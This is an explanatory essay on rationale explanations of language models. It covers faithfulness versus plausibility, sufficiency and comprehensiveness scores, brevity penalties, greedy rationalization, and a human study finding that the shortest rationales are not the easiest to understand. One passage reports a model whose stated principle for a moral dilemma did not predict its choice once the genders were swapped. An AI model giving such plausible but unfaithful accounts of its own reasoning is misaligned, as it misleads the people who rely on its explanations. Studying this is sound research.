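# Are the Shortest Rationales the Easiest to Understand? Brevity, Faithfulness and Human Understanding in Explanations of Language Models

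## What is a rationale, and what can it mean for one to be good?

A rationale is a subset of the words in a text that someone offers as the reason for a computer model's output on that text. If a model labels a film review as positive, the rationale might be the two words "wonderfully acted". Rationales are one way to try to explain the predictions of neural networks, which modern language software relies on. A network turns words into long lists of numbers and combines them through millions or billions of learned weights to make a prediction, and a doctor or a customer who wants to know the reason for it can't interpret these numbers. Many methods look for the shortest rationale, the smallest subset of the input that still makes the model give the same output, on the assumption that people find a few words easier to understand than many.

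Two kinds of model come up throughout this field. A text classifier takes a passage, assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list, say 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative", and outputs the most likely label. A language model gives each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in the text, and it writes by adding one at a time. In both cases, the question is which input words mattered for a single output, either a label or a word.

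In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish knowing the reasons for one decision, such as a rejected loan, from knowing the patterns a model follows in general. A rationale covers only one output on one text, so any conclusion about other texts is the reader's own inference.

### Kinds of explanation

Some models choose the rationale before they answer. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together, a generator that picks words from the input and an encoder that predicts from those words alone. One of their examples is a beer review with separate star ratings for look and smell. The rationale for the five-star look rating is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

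Other methods compute a rationale for a finished model by checking how its output responds to different parts of the input. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) does this for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Given a news sentence that begins "The Supreme Court on Tuesday rejected a challenge to the", the model's next word is "constitutionality". The words "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" are enough to produce it, so the rationale leaves out words such as "on Tuesday". A related but looser approach gives every input word an importance score, and the researcher keeps the top few as the rationale.

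A self-explanation is a model's own account of its answer, written as free text. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected such accounts from 18 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which continuing straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to continue straight, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of "not taking active measures".

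A reasoning trace is free text too, but the model writes it step by step before the final answer, and the answer depends on it. As Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, researchers introduced traces mainly to get better answers; their use as explanations is a by-product. Sun's running example is a fact-checking claim about the Rodney King riots and "the most populous county in the USA", with evidence that mentions Los Angeles County. A trace might read, "The riots took place in Los Angeles County. That county has more people than any other, so the evidence supports the claim." A rationale for the same answer could be the words "Rodney", "California" and "USA".

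Every word in a rationale comes from the input, so it can't contain anything invented, but it also doesn't show how the words combined. The trace gives a connection between them, though that connection isn't guaranteed to be the one that mattered.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg worried that a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, could mistake that explanation for the model's reasoning.

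*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, a second paper by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), uses an invented review to show that a rationale can be faithful without being convincing, or the reverse: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A classifier mistakenly labels the review negative because it has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" turns the label positive. "Iran" is therefore a faithful rationale, but most readers would reject it as a reason for the label. Readers would accept "disappointed" as a rationale, even though that word did not drive the decision.

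This is a problem for models that choose their rationale first. Researchers had generally accepted such rationales as faithful, since the predicting network provably received no other words. But the selecting network can settle on "negative" because of "Iran" and then pass along only "disappointed", from which the predicting network reaches the same label. The rationale is then faithful to the predicting network but not to the system as a whole. The selecting network could even signal the label through the positions of the words it chooses, regardless of what the words are. To test for such a signal, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the pattern of selected positions, without the text. On IMDB film reviews, it recovered the decisions of a model of Lei and colleagues' design 69% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They noted that this does not prove that the predicting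 network uses the signal, only that nothing in the design rules it out.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need one. Human raters measure plausibility instead. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so someone can always find an input on which it fails, and no method would meet a strict yes-or-no standard.

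Plausibility is easier to measure, usually by comparing the rationale with words that people marked as evidence. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with such marks, including film reviews. One of its measures counts a selected phrase as matching a human-marked phrase if the two share more than half of all the words they cover together. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, object that a single set of human marks is a poor standard for ambiguous tasks. People who label hate speech disagree about both the label and the reason, and a medical explanation that satisfies a layperson may not convince a doctor.

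### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

To put a number on faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues delete words and record what happens to the model's confidence. Write *x* for the full input, *r* for the rationale, *x* \ *r* for the input with the rationale removed, and *m*( ) for the probability that the model gives to the label it chose on the full input. Then:

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* \ *r*)

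The first formula confuses people because a low score is good. It means that the rationale alone keeps the model nearly as confident as the whole text did. For comprehensiveness, a high score is good, since removing the words that mattered should lower the model's confidence. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model grew more confident without the rationale, which would be strange if the rationale contained the real reasons for its prediction.

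Suppose a classifier labels this invented fifteen-word review positive with probability 0.90: "Bring tissues. The last hour is slow and very sad, yet nobody wanted to leave." Suppose also that no single word would get a positive label on its own. Here are two candidate rationales, with invented probabilities for "positive".

| Rationale | Probability on the rationale alone | Sufficiency (low is good) | Probability with the rationale removed | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
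|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring tissues" | 0.88 | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.90 − 0.74 = 0.16 |
| "sad, yet nobody wanted to leave" | 0.81 | 0.90 − 0.81 = 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 |

A method that looks for the fewest sufficient words will select "Bring tissues", which is shorter and has the better sufficiency score. A person who reads only those two words can't tell whether the film made the reviewer cry or the reviewer is joking about how bad it was. The phrase is enough for the classifier if, say, it appeared mostly in favourable reviews during training, but the reader has no way of knowing that.

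The six words make the answer fairly plain, and a reader might guess from them that the model gave the clause after "yet" more weight than "sad", though that guess could be wrong. If "nobody" were changed to "everybody", someone who had read the six words would expect a negative label, while someone who had read only "Bring tissues" would have no reason to expect a change. Neither score shows which reader is right, because both come from deleting words, and none of the five probabilities in the example comes from a review with a word swapped.

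Other researchers compute these scores differently, which matters when comparing results. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) records only whether the predicted label changes, not the size of the drop, and treats high sufficiency as good. The two rationales above would tie, because each keeps the label positive on its own and removing either one doesn't flip it, since 0.55 is still more than half.

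DeYoung and colleagues scored the words of film reviews with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. Averaged over rationales containing from 1% to 50% of the words, comprehensiveness was 0.187 and sufficiency 0.093. Ranking the words at random gave 0.058 and 0.330. So the two measures distinguish LIME's choice of words from a random one, at least for that classifier.

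Tests that remove words from the input may work less well on today's large language models. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that such a model may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is removed, because it can fall back on what it learned in training, and that it may refuse to answer if the input is mangled. Low comprehensiveness is then hard to interpret, because the rationale may have been wrong about what the model used, or it may have been right and the model reached the same answer another way once those words were missing.

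### Predicting the model

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's outputs. Mayne and colleagues call accuracy with an explanation minus accuracy without one the simulatability gain. They subtract the accuracy without an explanation because people can often guess what a model will do from common sense.

In forward simulation, people predict the model's output on a new input. Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed showing people an input together with its explanation. Because many explanations reveal the output, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had people study explained examples and then predict the model's output on new inputs.

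In counterfactual simulation, people see a model's output on one input, along with an explanation, and predict its output on an altered version of that input. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted people to say what must change for the model to give a different answer. Hase and Bansal instead altered the input themselves and asked people to predict the output, which is easier to run at scale. Recent work such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses Hase and Bansal's version.

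The counterfactual test can catch a plausible explanation that leads to wrong predictions, as GPT-5.2's dilemma shows. Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, so that going straight would now kill the four women. Anyone who relied on the model's principle of "not taking active measures" would predict that it would go straight again, but it swerved into the men.

Researchers disagree about what success on such a test would show. Mayne and colleagues consider an explanation faithful to the extent that it improves prediction. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) instead treats simulatability as a measure of usefulness. The second reading is safer when people make the predictions, because they bring their own knowledge and mistakes to the task.

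### What "intuitive" may mean

The case for short rationales began as an assumption. Lei and colleagues wrote that they would "assume that a short selection is interpretable" and moved on to the optimisation. Vafa and colleagues appealed to the intuition that "the smaller the rationale, the easier it is to interpret". Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out to test the idea in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, describing it as the belief that shorter rationales are "more intuitive to humans". "Intuitive" can mean at least four different things.

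A good rationale may mean one that people like. Researchers can test this by asking people to pick the better of two explanations or to rate each one. But liking is a weak guide to anything else. Hase and Bansal collected ratings alongside their counterfactual tests, and the ratings did not appear to predict which explanations helped.

A good rationale may be one that people can read quickly. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that a decision at a hospital bedside leaves little time for an explanation, while a scientist may be willing to spend hours on one. Sun and colleagues estimate ease of comprehension without testing readers. They use the entropy of the importance scores, which is low when one word has nearly all the importance, but low entropy doesn't show that people read the explanation faster.

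A good rationale may be one whose words are enough to recover the answer. Shen and colleagues tested this by showing people only the rationale, with the rest of the review hidden, and asking them to guess whether the review was positive. The experiment used only reviews that the model had labelled correctly, so a correct guess about the review was also a correct guess about the model's label. A person can do well at this task with an ordinary command of English and no knowledge of how the model works.

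A good rationale may also be one whose words are enough to predict the model's output on other text. This is the hardest of the four standards to meet and the closest to what people usually mean by understanding a model. Anyone who sees the word "disappointed" can recover the negative label on the review about Iran, but will wrongly expect the label to stay negative when "Hawaii" replaces "Iran".

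## Why do explanation methods look for the shortest rationale, and how do they find it?

If a method required only that the selected words be enough to keep the model's output, it could return the whole text every time. That would explain nothing, because the reader already has the text. The method therefore needs another criterion for choosing words, and in most methods this is a preference for fewer of them.

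Researchers who want mathematical guarantees look for an abductive explanation, a set of input values that fixes the prediction whatever the other inputs are. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) notes that the definition must also require that no smaller part of the set fixes the prediction. Without this condition, the full input would trivially qualify.

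That is a good argument for dropping redundant words, but not for preferring the shortest rationale. A text can have several rationales from which nothing can be dropped, and they can differ in length. In the invented film review, "Bring tissues" was one, since neither word was enough alone. A longer phrase could be another, if deleting any word from it would flip the label. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) finds such sets of inputs by checking the inputs one at a time and discarding any that aren't needed for the decision. The result depends on the order of checking and may not be the smallest set, but the paper doesn't require the smallest. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) looks for the smallest set, as "the most concise justification possible".

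The argument for the smallest rationale usually rests on an assumption about readers, as it did for Lei's and Vafa's teams. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, write that the smallest subset is "typically assumed to provide a better interpretation", and cite five earlier papers in support. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) says that long and scattered rationales are penalised to make rationales "human-intelligible". Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, describe models that predict from concise rationales as "more interpretable" but less accurate. They measured accuracy, but their only evidence for interpretability was the rationales' overlap with passages that people had marked, which is a measure of plausibility.

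None of the teams led by Lei, Vafa, Paranjape and Bassan gave readers rationales of different lengths to test whether shorter ones were easier to understand.

### Training a model to choose

Lei and colleagues built the preference for brevity into training. Their generator gives each word of a review a probability of selection, and then draws a mask from those probabilities, a string of ones and zeros with a one for every word to keep. The encoder predicts a star rating from those words, and nobody tells the generator which ones are right. Both networks learn from a single cost:

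cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between kept and dropped)

The researchers set the weights λ₁ and λ₂. λ₁ adds a penalty for every word in the rationale, and λ₂ makes the penalty higher for scattered words than for a phrase.

Lei and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so an error of half a star is 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the loss. One of the values they used for λ₁ was 0.0003, and they set λ₂ to twice λ₁. With these values, keeping the six words "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" adds a penalty of 6 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.003. Keeping six isolated words would add 6 × 0.0003 + 12 × 0.0006 = 0.009, nearly as much as getting the rating wrong by half a star. Keeping a word lowers the total loss only if it reduces the error term by more than the penalty it adds.

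Training is difficult because each word is either in or out, while the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error needs quantities that change smoothly. Lei and colleagues instead draw a few masks for each review, compute the loss for each one, and adjust the generator so that masks with a low loss become more likely. The gradient of the expected loss equals the average of loss × ∇log *p*(mask), which they can estimate from the sampled masks.

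The loss compares the prediction with the true rating, not with the encoder's prediction from the whole review, so the rationale has no full-text prediction to preserve. The loss also doesn't strictly require the rationale to be sufficient, because a shorter rationale can make up for a larger error. Vafa and colleagues point out that losses of this kind sometimes produce empty rationales.

Lei and colleagues tested the rationales on 994 beer reviews in which people had labelled each sentence with the aspect it describes. For appearance, their best model kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those came from sentences about appearance. A comparison model that selected words by attention, the weight a network gives each word when combining them, reached 80.6%. For palate, the best model scored 80.2% and the attention model 65.3%, with 7% of the words selected.

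These are good results, but the score depends only on the words a rationale contains, so leaving out something important never lowers it. A single word from the right sentence would score 100%, even if a reader learned little from it. The researchers also used their own judgement to set the length, choosing λ₁ so that the rationales were "neither too long nor too short".

They also tried rationales as search queries on AskUbuntu, a technical help forum. Rationales with about 12% of a question's words found similar questions slightly better than the full body of the question did, scoring 54.6 out of 100 against 53.0. Rationales with 33% of the words scored 55.6. The titles users had written, at about 10% of the words, scored 60.0, so a short text could do better than the model's rationales.

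*Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still uses this design. It trains a smaller selecting model to imitate a larger one and tests it on film reviews and other data.

### Three ways to control length

A charge for every word never stops pushing the length down, even when the rationale is already short. Paranjape and colleagues compared this charge with two alternatives, in models that select whole sentences. In each case the total cost is the prediction error plus one of these terms:

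- **A charge on everything kept:** λ × (amount kept).
- **A charge above a threshold:** λ × max(0, amount kept − π), where π is a target share of the text. Below the target, brevity earns nothing more.
- **An information bottleneck:** β × the sum over sentences of θ ln(θ/π) + (1 − θ) ln((1 − θ)/(1 − π)), where θ is the probability of keeping that sentence.

The bottleneck, an idea from information theory, aims to pass on as little as possible about the input and as much as possible about the answer. Here it becomes a penalty for moving a sentence's selection probability away from the target π in either direction. With π = 0.2, the penalty before weighting by β is zero for a sentence with a 20% chance of selection, 1.15 at 90% and 0.18 at 1%. Unlike a penalty on length, this term can raise a probability that is below the target.

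On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the target was to keep 20% of the sentences. The bottleneck model's masks kept 22% on average, while the threshold model's kept only 4%. On film reviews, where the target was 40%, the two models were close, at 42% and 38%.

The table gives weighted F1 scores for predicting the right label. This measure combines precision and recall for each label, then averages the results, giving more weight to more common labels. The last column is for a model that Paranjape and colleagues trained and tested only on the evidence that people had marked.

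| Task | Target share of sentences | Full text | Charge on everything | Charge above threshold | Bottleneck | Human-marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 40% | 91.0 | 78.6 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 97.0 |
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 20% | 89.5 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 91.8 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 25% | 66.8 | 59.7 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 76.6 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 20% | 65.6 | 62.5 | 63.7 | 65.2 | 85.9 |
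| Clinical trial results (Evidence Inference) | 20% | 52.1 | 38.9 | 44.7 | 46.3 | 71.7 |

Shen and colleagues cite the drop from 91.0 to 84.0 on film reviews as an example of researchers knowingly giving up performance for brevity. The drop was almost twice as large with a simple penalty on length. But I don't think brevity explains all of it, because models given only the evidence people had marked did better on every task than models given the full text. If the people marking the evidence already knew the right label, that may explain part of the advantage. Even so, much of the loss seems to come from choosing the wrong sentences.

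Two other results suggest the same. A selecting model trained without a length penalty scored 78.2 on film reviews, lower than all three models trained with one. The bottleneck scored 93.5 when Paranjape and colleagues applied it to single words with a different network.

The bottleneck model can misclassify a review by selecting the wrong sentences. One reviewer of *Babe: Pig in the City* praises the original *Babe*, mentions the sequel's good press, and then explains why the sequel was painful to watch. The model selected sentences with the praise and predicted a positive review.

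### Greedy rationalization

Training a selector doesn't work well for a language model, which makes a prediction at every word and needs a separate rationale for each one. The network shares its internal representations between positions, so words left out of one rationale could still affect the prediction through another. Vafa and colleagues therefore leave selection out of training and search for a rationale afterwards. They look for the smallest set *S* of earlier words for which the model's most likely next word is the same as with the full context. Sufficiency is a strict condition, so they reject even a very short set if it changes the top word.

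The shortest rationale is hard to find because there are so many sets of words to check. Thirty earlier words have 2³⁰ subsets, more than a billion. Scoring the words separately doesn't solve the problem, because a word's value depends on the other words in the set. For example, "not" and "bad" may together suggest the right word even if each suggests the wrong one alone.

Finding the smallest set is NP-hard. A method that could always do it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length, could be used to solve a very large class of other problems in polynomial time, and nobody has found a way to do that. Bassan and colleagues prove that a closely related problem is hard by translating logical formulas into neural networks, so that finding a small enough sufficient set of a network's inputs would settle whether any choice of true and false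 values satisfies the formula.

Greedy rationalization adds one word at a time, so it isn't guaranteed to find the shortest rationale. It begins with the word just before the one being explained, because GPT-2 can't make its prediction without that word. This is why "the" appeared in the rationale for "constitutionality". The method then tries each remaining word and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the word the model predicted.

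In Vafa and colleagues' illustration, the model predicts "bark" after a phrase about loud and hungry dogs. The rationale so far is "dogs". Adding "The" gives "bark" a probability of 0.04, "and" gives 0.03, "hungry" 0.13 and "loud" 0.41. The method therefore adds "loud" and continues adding words until "bark" is the most likely next word. It never removes a word it has added, and it can overlook two words that help only as a pair. But on a set of test sentences it took 0.3 seconds on average, while trying every subset took more than a minute.

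GPT-2 learned from complete text, so it behaves strangely when words are missing. If it receives only the word "the", placed anywhere but the start, its top prediction for the next word is another "the". Vafa and colleagues fixed this with further training. Half the time, the model received the full context. Otherwise, they picked a length at random and then a random set of that many tokens (words or pieces of words). Picking from all subsets with equal chance would rarely have produced short ones, because nearly all subsets of a 1,024-token text contain about half of it. The extra training took 15 hours on a single graphics chip and didn't make the model worse at predicting complete text.

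The rationale then explains the retrained model, and retraining can change the rationale's length. In the first experiment below, greedy rationales averaged 13.1 tokens on the original GPT-2 and 7.1 after retraining. So the shortest rationale depends partly on how well the model handles input with missing tokens, which has little to do with what a reader needs.

For that experiment, Vafa and colleagues wrote passages that each contain a known clue and an irrelevant sentence. In one, a traveller's flight lands in Japan, the traveller mentions a dream about a grandmother, and GPT-2 completes "I was staying in the capital," with "Tokyo". A good rationale should contain "Japan" and nothing about the dream. The rival methods rank words by attention or by gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. They then add words in that order until the model makes its original prediction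 again.

| Method | Tokens, passages with a known clue | Length relative to the optimum | Free of the irrelevant sentence | Tokens, Lambada | F1 against human rationales, Lambada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 7.1 | 1.2 | 43% | 17.9 | 0.35 |
| Attention, all layers | 14.5 | 2.6 | 2% | 48.7 | 0.28 |
| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 2.9 | 13% | 54.6 | 0.25 |
| Gradient size | 22.5 | 4.1 | 6% | 60.2 | 0.22 |

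Greedy search is the best of these methods at finding short sufficient sets, and it always included the clue. Its rationales were only 1.2 times as long as the shortest possible, although Vafa and colleagues could check this on just 40 passages, all of whose shortest rationales had six tokens or fewer. However, in 57% of cases the rationale included something from the irrelevant sentence, even though the model made the same prediction without that sentence.

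The Lambada columns compare the rationales with human ones. Lambada is a collection of narrative passages whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context. For 107 of them, one volunteer ranked 15 words by how much they would help someone guess the last word. A second volunteer saw the words one at a time in that order, with blanks for the rest, and guessed after each. The human rationale is the set of words the second volunteer had seen by the first correct guess, which averaged 6.0 words.

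Vafa and colleagues designed this procedure to produce rationales that are "both minimal and sufficient for humans", so the benchmark favours brevity. Suppose a human rationale has six words and a method's rationale contains all of them. The method scores 0.50 if its rationale has 18 words in total but only 0.18 if it has 60, although it found the same evidence in both cases. Vafa and colleagues report that after five tokens, averaging attention over all layers matched the human rationales better than greedy search did. It scored lower in the end because it needed many more words to recover the prediction.

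The volunteers' guesses show that six well-chosen words can be enough for a person to recover a missing word. But a person chose those words for another person, and nobody tried to guess anything from the model's rationales.

### What it means to leave a word out

A method that tests whether some words are sufficient has to replace the others, and Bassan and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this. It can use a fixed blank, such as the mask token that the language model BERT uses for a hidden word. It can choose replacements at random and require the label to stay the same with high probability. Or it can require the label to stay the same for every possible replacement within some range, which is the strictest test and the one used for abductive explanations.

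Finding the smallest set is hard under all three tests. With blanks the problem is NP-complete, and under the strictest test it belongs to a class believed to be harder still. For blanks and random fillings, Bassan and colleagues prove that even guaranteeing a set within a factor of *n*^(1−ε) of the smallest is NP-hard, where *n* is the number of inputs and ε is any small positive number. Returning the entire text is at most a factor of *n* too long, so the best practical guarantee is barely better than no selection. These are worst-case results, so they are consistent with the good results of greedy search on ordinary sentences. *FAME* (2026) keeps a strict guarantee for neural networks by analysing a cautious approximation of the network, but its sets can include inputs that the network itself doesn't need.

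Bassan and colleagues' solution resembles Lei and colleagues' design. They train one network to output both a label and a set of words, then run it again on those words alone. The training loss penalises changes in the label and larger sets. Without the penalty on size, they explain, the network would tend to choose large sets, since these are more likely to be sufficient.

On IMDB film reviews, the length of the rationale depended on what replaced the removed words. The network kept 29% of the words when blanks replaced the rest and 50% when random words did. In one negative review, words such as "Don't" and "off" were enough with blanks, but longer phrases such as "really hard" and "wandering off the tv" were needed with random words.

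An older method, Anchors, kept only about 1% of the words. The label stayed the same in 89% of reviews when the other words were replaced with random ones, but in only 40% when they were replaced with blanks. So whether that 1% counts as sufficient depends on how the other words are replaced, which a reader would never see.

Bassan and colleagues call both versions of the negative review's rationale "intuitive", but they scored the method on speed, size and faithfulness and didn't ask readers. *TEFM* (2026) applies a similar recipe to a large language model that makes predictions from structured data. It argues that users "require evidence that decisions are justified by the input data" and evaluates how much information remains at each length.

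### The shortest prompt

Much of the recent work on large language models looks for a minimal input for reasons other than explanation. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) keeps only the highest-scoring tokens of a prompt to save money and time. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) looks for the shortest stretch of preceding text from which a model still predicts the next token correctly and confidently, to learn how much context is needed to predict language.

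In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) suggest that shorter prompts with the same results could clarify which information a model relies on. Their system has a language model rewrite a prompt in fewer words, so the result isn't strictly a rationale. On 60 machine-written prompts, the rewritten versions averaged 4% to 25% of the original length, depending on the method and model, and the outputs scored as similar in meaning on an automatic measure. Juston and colleagues warn that a prompt which reproduces one output may fail after a small change to the task. They leave studies with people to future work.

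Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, stay closer to the idea of a rationale because they only delete text. They use delta debugging, which programmers developed to shrink an input that triggers a bug. It splits the text into pieces and checks whether one piece alone, or everything except one piece, still gives the same output. If so, it continues with the smaller text, and if not, it tries finer pieces. They applied it to a 1,749-character worked example that teaches a model to turn programming requests into logical formulas. Across six open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, they could delete 65% of the example on average. The method tended to keep labels and formulas and delete explanations of how one request related to the next.

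They then gave each model's shortened prompt to the other five. Llama-3.3-70B had the shortest, at about 29 tokens, and the others got less than half of the output right with it. Qwen-2.5-32B's 63-token prompt didn't work for any other model. A second run, with some randomness in the outputs, left Qwen with 97 tokens, and the other models reached 93% on average. Alfageeh and colleagues conclude that a model which compresses too far removes content that other models still need. The experiment shortened only one prompt, and longer versions didn't always transfer better, since Gemma's 90 tokens worked better for other models than Mistral's 153. They describe the prompts that transferred well as "highly legible", but all the readers in the experiment were language models.

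## Do people understand the shortest rationales best?

In 2022, Shen and colleagues asked people to guess the sentiment of film reviews from rationales of five different lengths, an experiment the designers of these methods had not run. Readers did no better with the shortest rationales than with randomly chosen stretches of text.

### A model with a word budget

For the experiment, Shen and colleagues needed a model that could produce a rationale of any chosen length, so they built LimitedInk. It has the same two-part design as Lei and colleagues' model, but the researcher sets the number of words, *k*, in advance, for example at 10% of the text.

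Many earlier selectors decided on each word separately. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a review contains "not life-affirming", and such a selector can keep "life-affirming" but drop "not". LimitedInk instead chooses among all the words to fill *k* places. The selecting network gives every word a score, then the training procedure adds random noise to the scores and gives nearly all the weight to the word with the highest resulting score. It repeats this draw *k* times, and each word keeps the highest weight it received. This technique, Gumbel-softmax sampling, produces weights that are close to 0 or 1 but still change smoothly, so the network can learn by small adjustments.

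Two draws can land on the same word, so *k* draws don't guarantee *k* words. LimitedInk therefore adds two penalties to the classification error, where *m* is the list of weights, one per word:

penalty = λ₁ × Σ|*m*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ₋₁| + λ₂ × ‖sort(*m*) − target‖

The first term penalizes switching between kept and dropped words, much like Lei and colleagues' term. The second controls length by sorting the weights from lowest to highest and comparing them with a target list of zeros followed by *k* ones.

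In a ten-word text with *k* = 3, if three words have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the rest have zero, the sorted list differs from the target by 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. If five words have a weight of 0.6 each, the total weight is 3, but the difference is 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.4. The penalty therefore pushes the network to give three words weights near 1 instead of spreading the same total over five.

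For each of five tasks, Shen and colleagues trained five versions of their model, with rationales limited to 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the text, and reported the version that classified best. The table compares that version with the information-bottleneck model of Paranjape and colleagues. Classification scores are weighted F1, and overlap is the F1 score of the rationales against words that people marked as evidence.

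| Task | Full text | Bottleneck | LimitedInk | LimitedInk's best length | Overlap, bottleneck | Overlap, LimitedInk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 50% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 40% | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 30% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
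| Clinical trial results (Evidence Inference) | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.07 | 0.07 |

LimitedInk looks like the better classifier, but some of its lead may come from longer rationales, since the bottleneck model's target length was lower on every task. The BoolQ row is also doubtful, because Paranjape and colleagues had reported 0.65 for their own model on that task. For this experiment, however, LimitedInk only has to be a fair representative of models that choose a rationale before they answer, and its scores are good enough for that.

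On none of the five tasks did the classifier itself do best with 10% or 20% of the text.

### What the readers saw

Shen and colleagues randomly chose 100 film reviews that the model had labelled correctly. They made ten versions of each, five with LimitedInk's rationales and five with random text of the same lengths. People can guess more from more words, even random ones, so the random versions show how much of the improvement comes from length alone. The random text was also split into about as many separate pieces as LimitedInk's rationales. Otherwise, the study would have compared LimitedInk's phrases with scattered single words.

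Ellipses of random length replaced everything else, so readers couldn't tell how long the original review was. They chose a sentiment for the full review and rated their confidence from 1 ("I guess randomly") to 5 ("very confident").

The instructions illustrated the scale with a positive review of the film *Trees Lounge*. A reader who saw "i liked this movie alot" and praise for the director could choose 5. Someone who saw only that the main character is a loser and finds a love interest should choose 3, because those details describe the plot and may have little to do with the reviewer's opinion.

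Someone who read the same review at several lengths could have combined what each version showed. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues divided the reviews into 20 batches of five, and divided 200 recruits from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, into ten groups. Within a batch, each group had a single assignment with all five reviews, each at a different length. The first group saw the first review at 10%, the second review at 20% and so on. The next group saw the first review at 20%, and the rotation continued until every review had appeared at every length. Five groups read LimitedInk's rationales and five read random text.

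Of the 200 recruits, 110 took part, and they completed 1,169 of 1,400 assignments. Each assignment contained one review at each length, so they made 5,845 guesses, or about 585 for each combination of length and method.

### Accuracy by length

When the text shown was 10% of the review, readers of LimitedInk's rationales guessed correctly 61% of the time and readers of random text 63%. For the other lengths, Shen and colleagues plotted accuracy and published recall in a table. Recall is the share of positive reviews, or of negative ones, that readers labelled correctly. The next table averages the recall for positive and negative reviews, which equals accuracy when half of the reviews are positive. The word counts assume that reviews average 728 words, the figure that *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) gives for this collection.

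| Length | Approximate words | LimitedInk | Random text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73 | 57.0% | 63.5% | −6.5 |
| 20% | 146 | 69.0% | 67.0% | +2.0 |
| 30% | 218 | 77.0% | 69.5% | +7.5 |
| 40% | 291 | 80.5% | 71.0% | +9.5 |
| 50% | 364 | 81.0% | 73.5% | +7.5 |

With about 585 guesses in each cell, the difference between two cells would have a standard error of nearly three percentage points if the guesses were independent. The actual error is somewhat larger because the same people made many of the guesses. LimitedInk's lead at 20% could easily be chance, but its leads from 30% upwards are about three or four standard errors and probably aren't. LimitedInk finds informative words, but readers benefit from them only once the rationale is fairly long.

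Shen and colleagues conclude that the information people need "only starts to saturate at around 40%" of the text, while most earlier work on the same reviews extracted 10% to 30%. According to Jain and colleagues, people marked an average of 31% of the text in these reviews as evidence, which is close to where saturation begins.

Only the step from 40% to 50% shows the levelling off. Nobody in the experiment read 70% of a review or a whole one, so it's unclear whether 81% is close to the best these readers could do. Readers did poorly at the shortest length but gained almost nothing from the last 73 words, so the results don't mean that longer is always better.

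### A third answer

The first row of the table is inconsistent with the published accuracy of 61%. Readers at 10% recognised 56% of the negative reviews and 58% of the positive ones, and no weighted average of the two can reach 61%. The figures for random text are consistent, since 57% and 70% average 63.5%.

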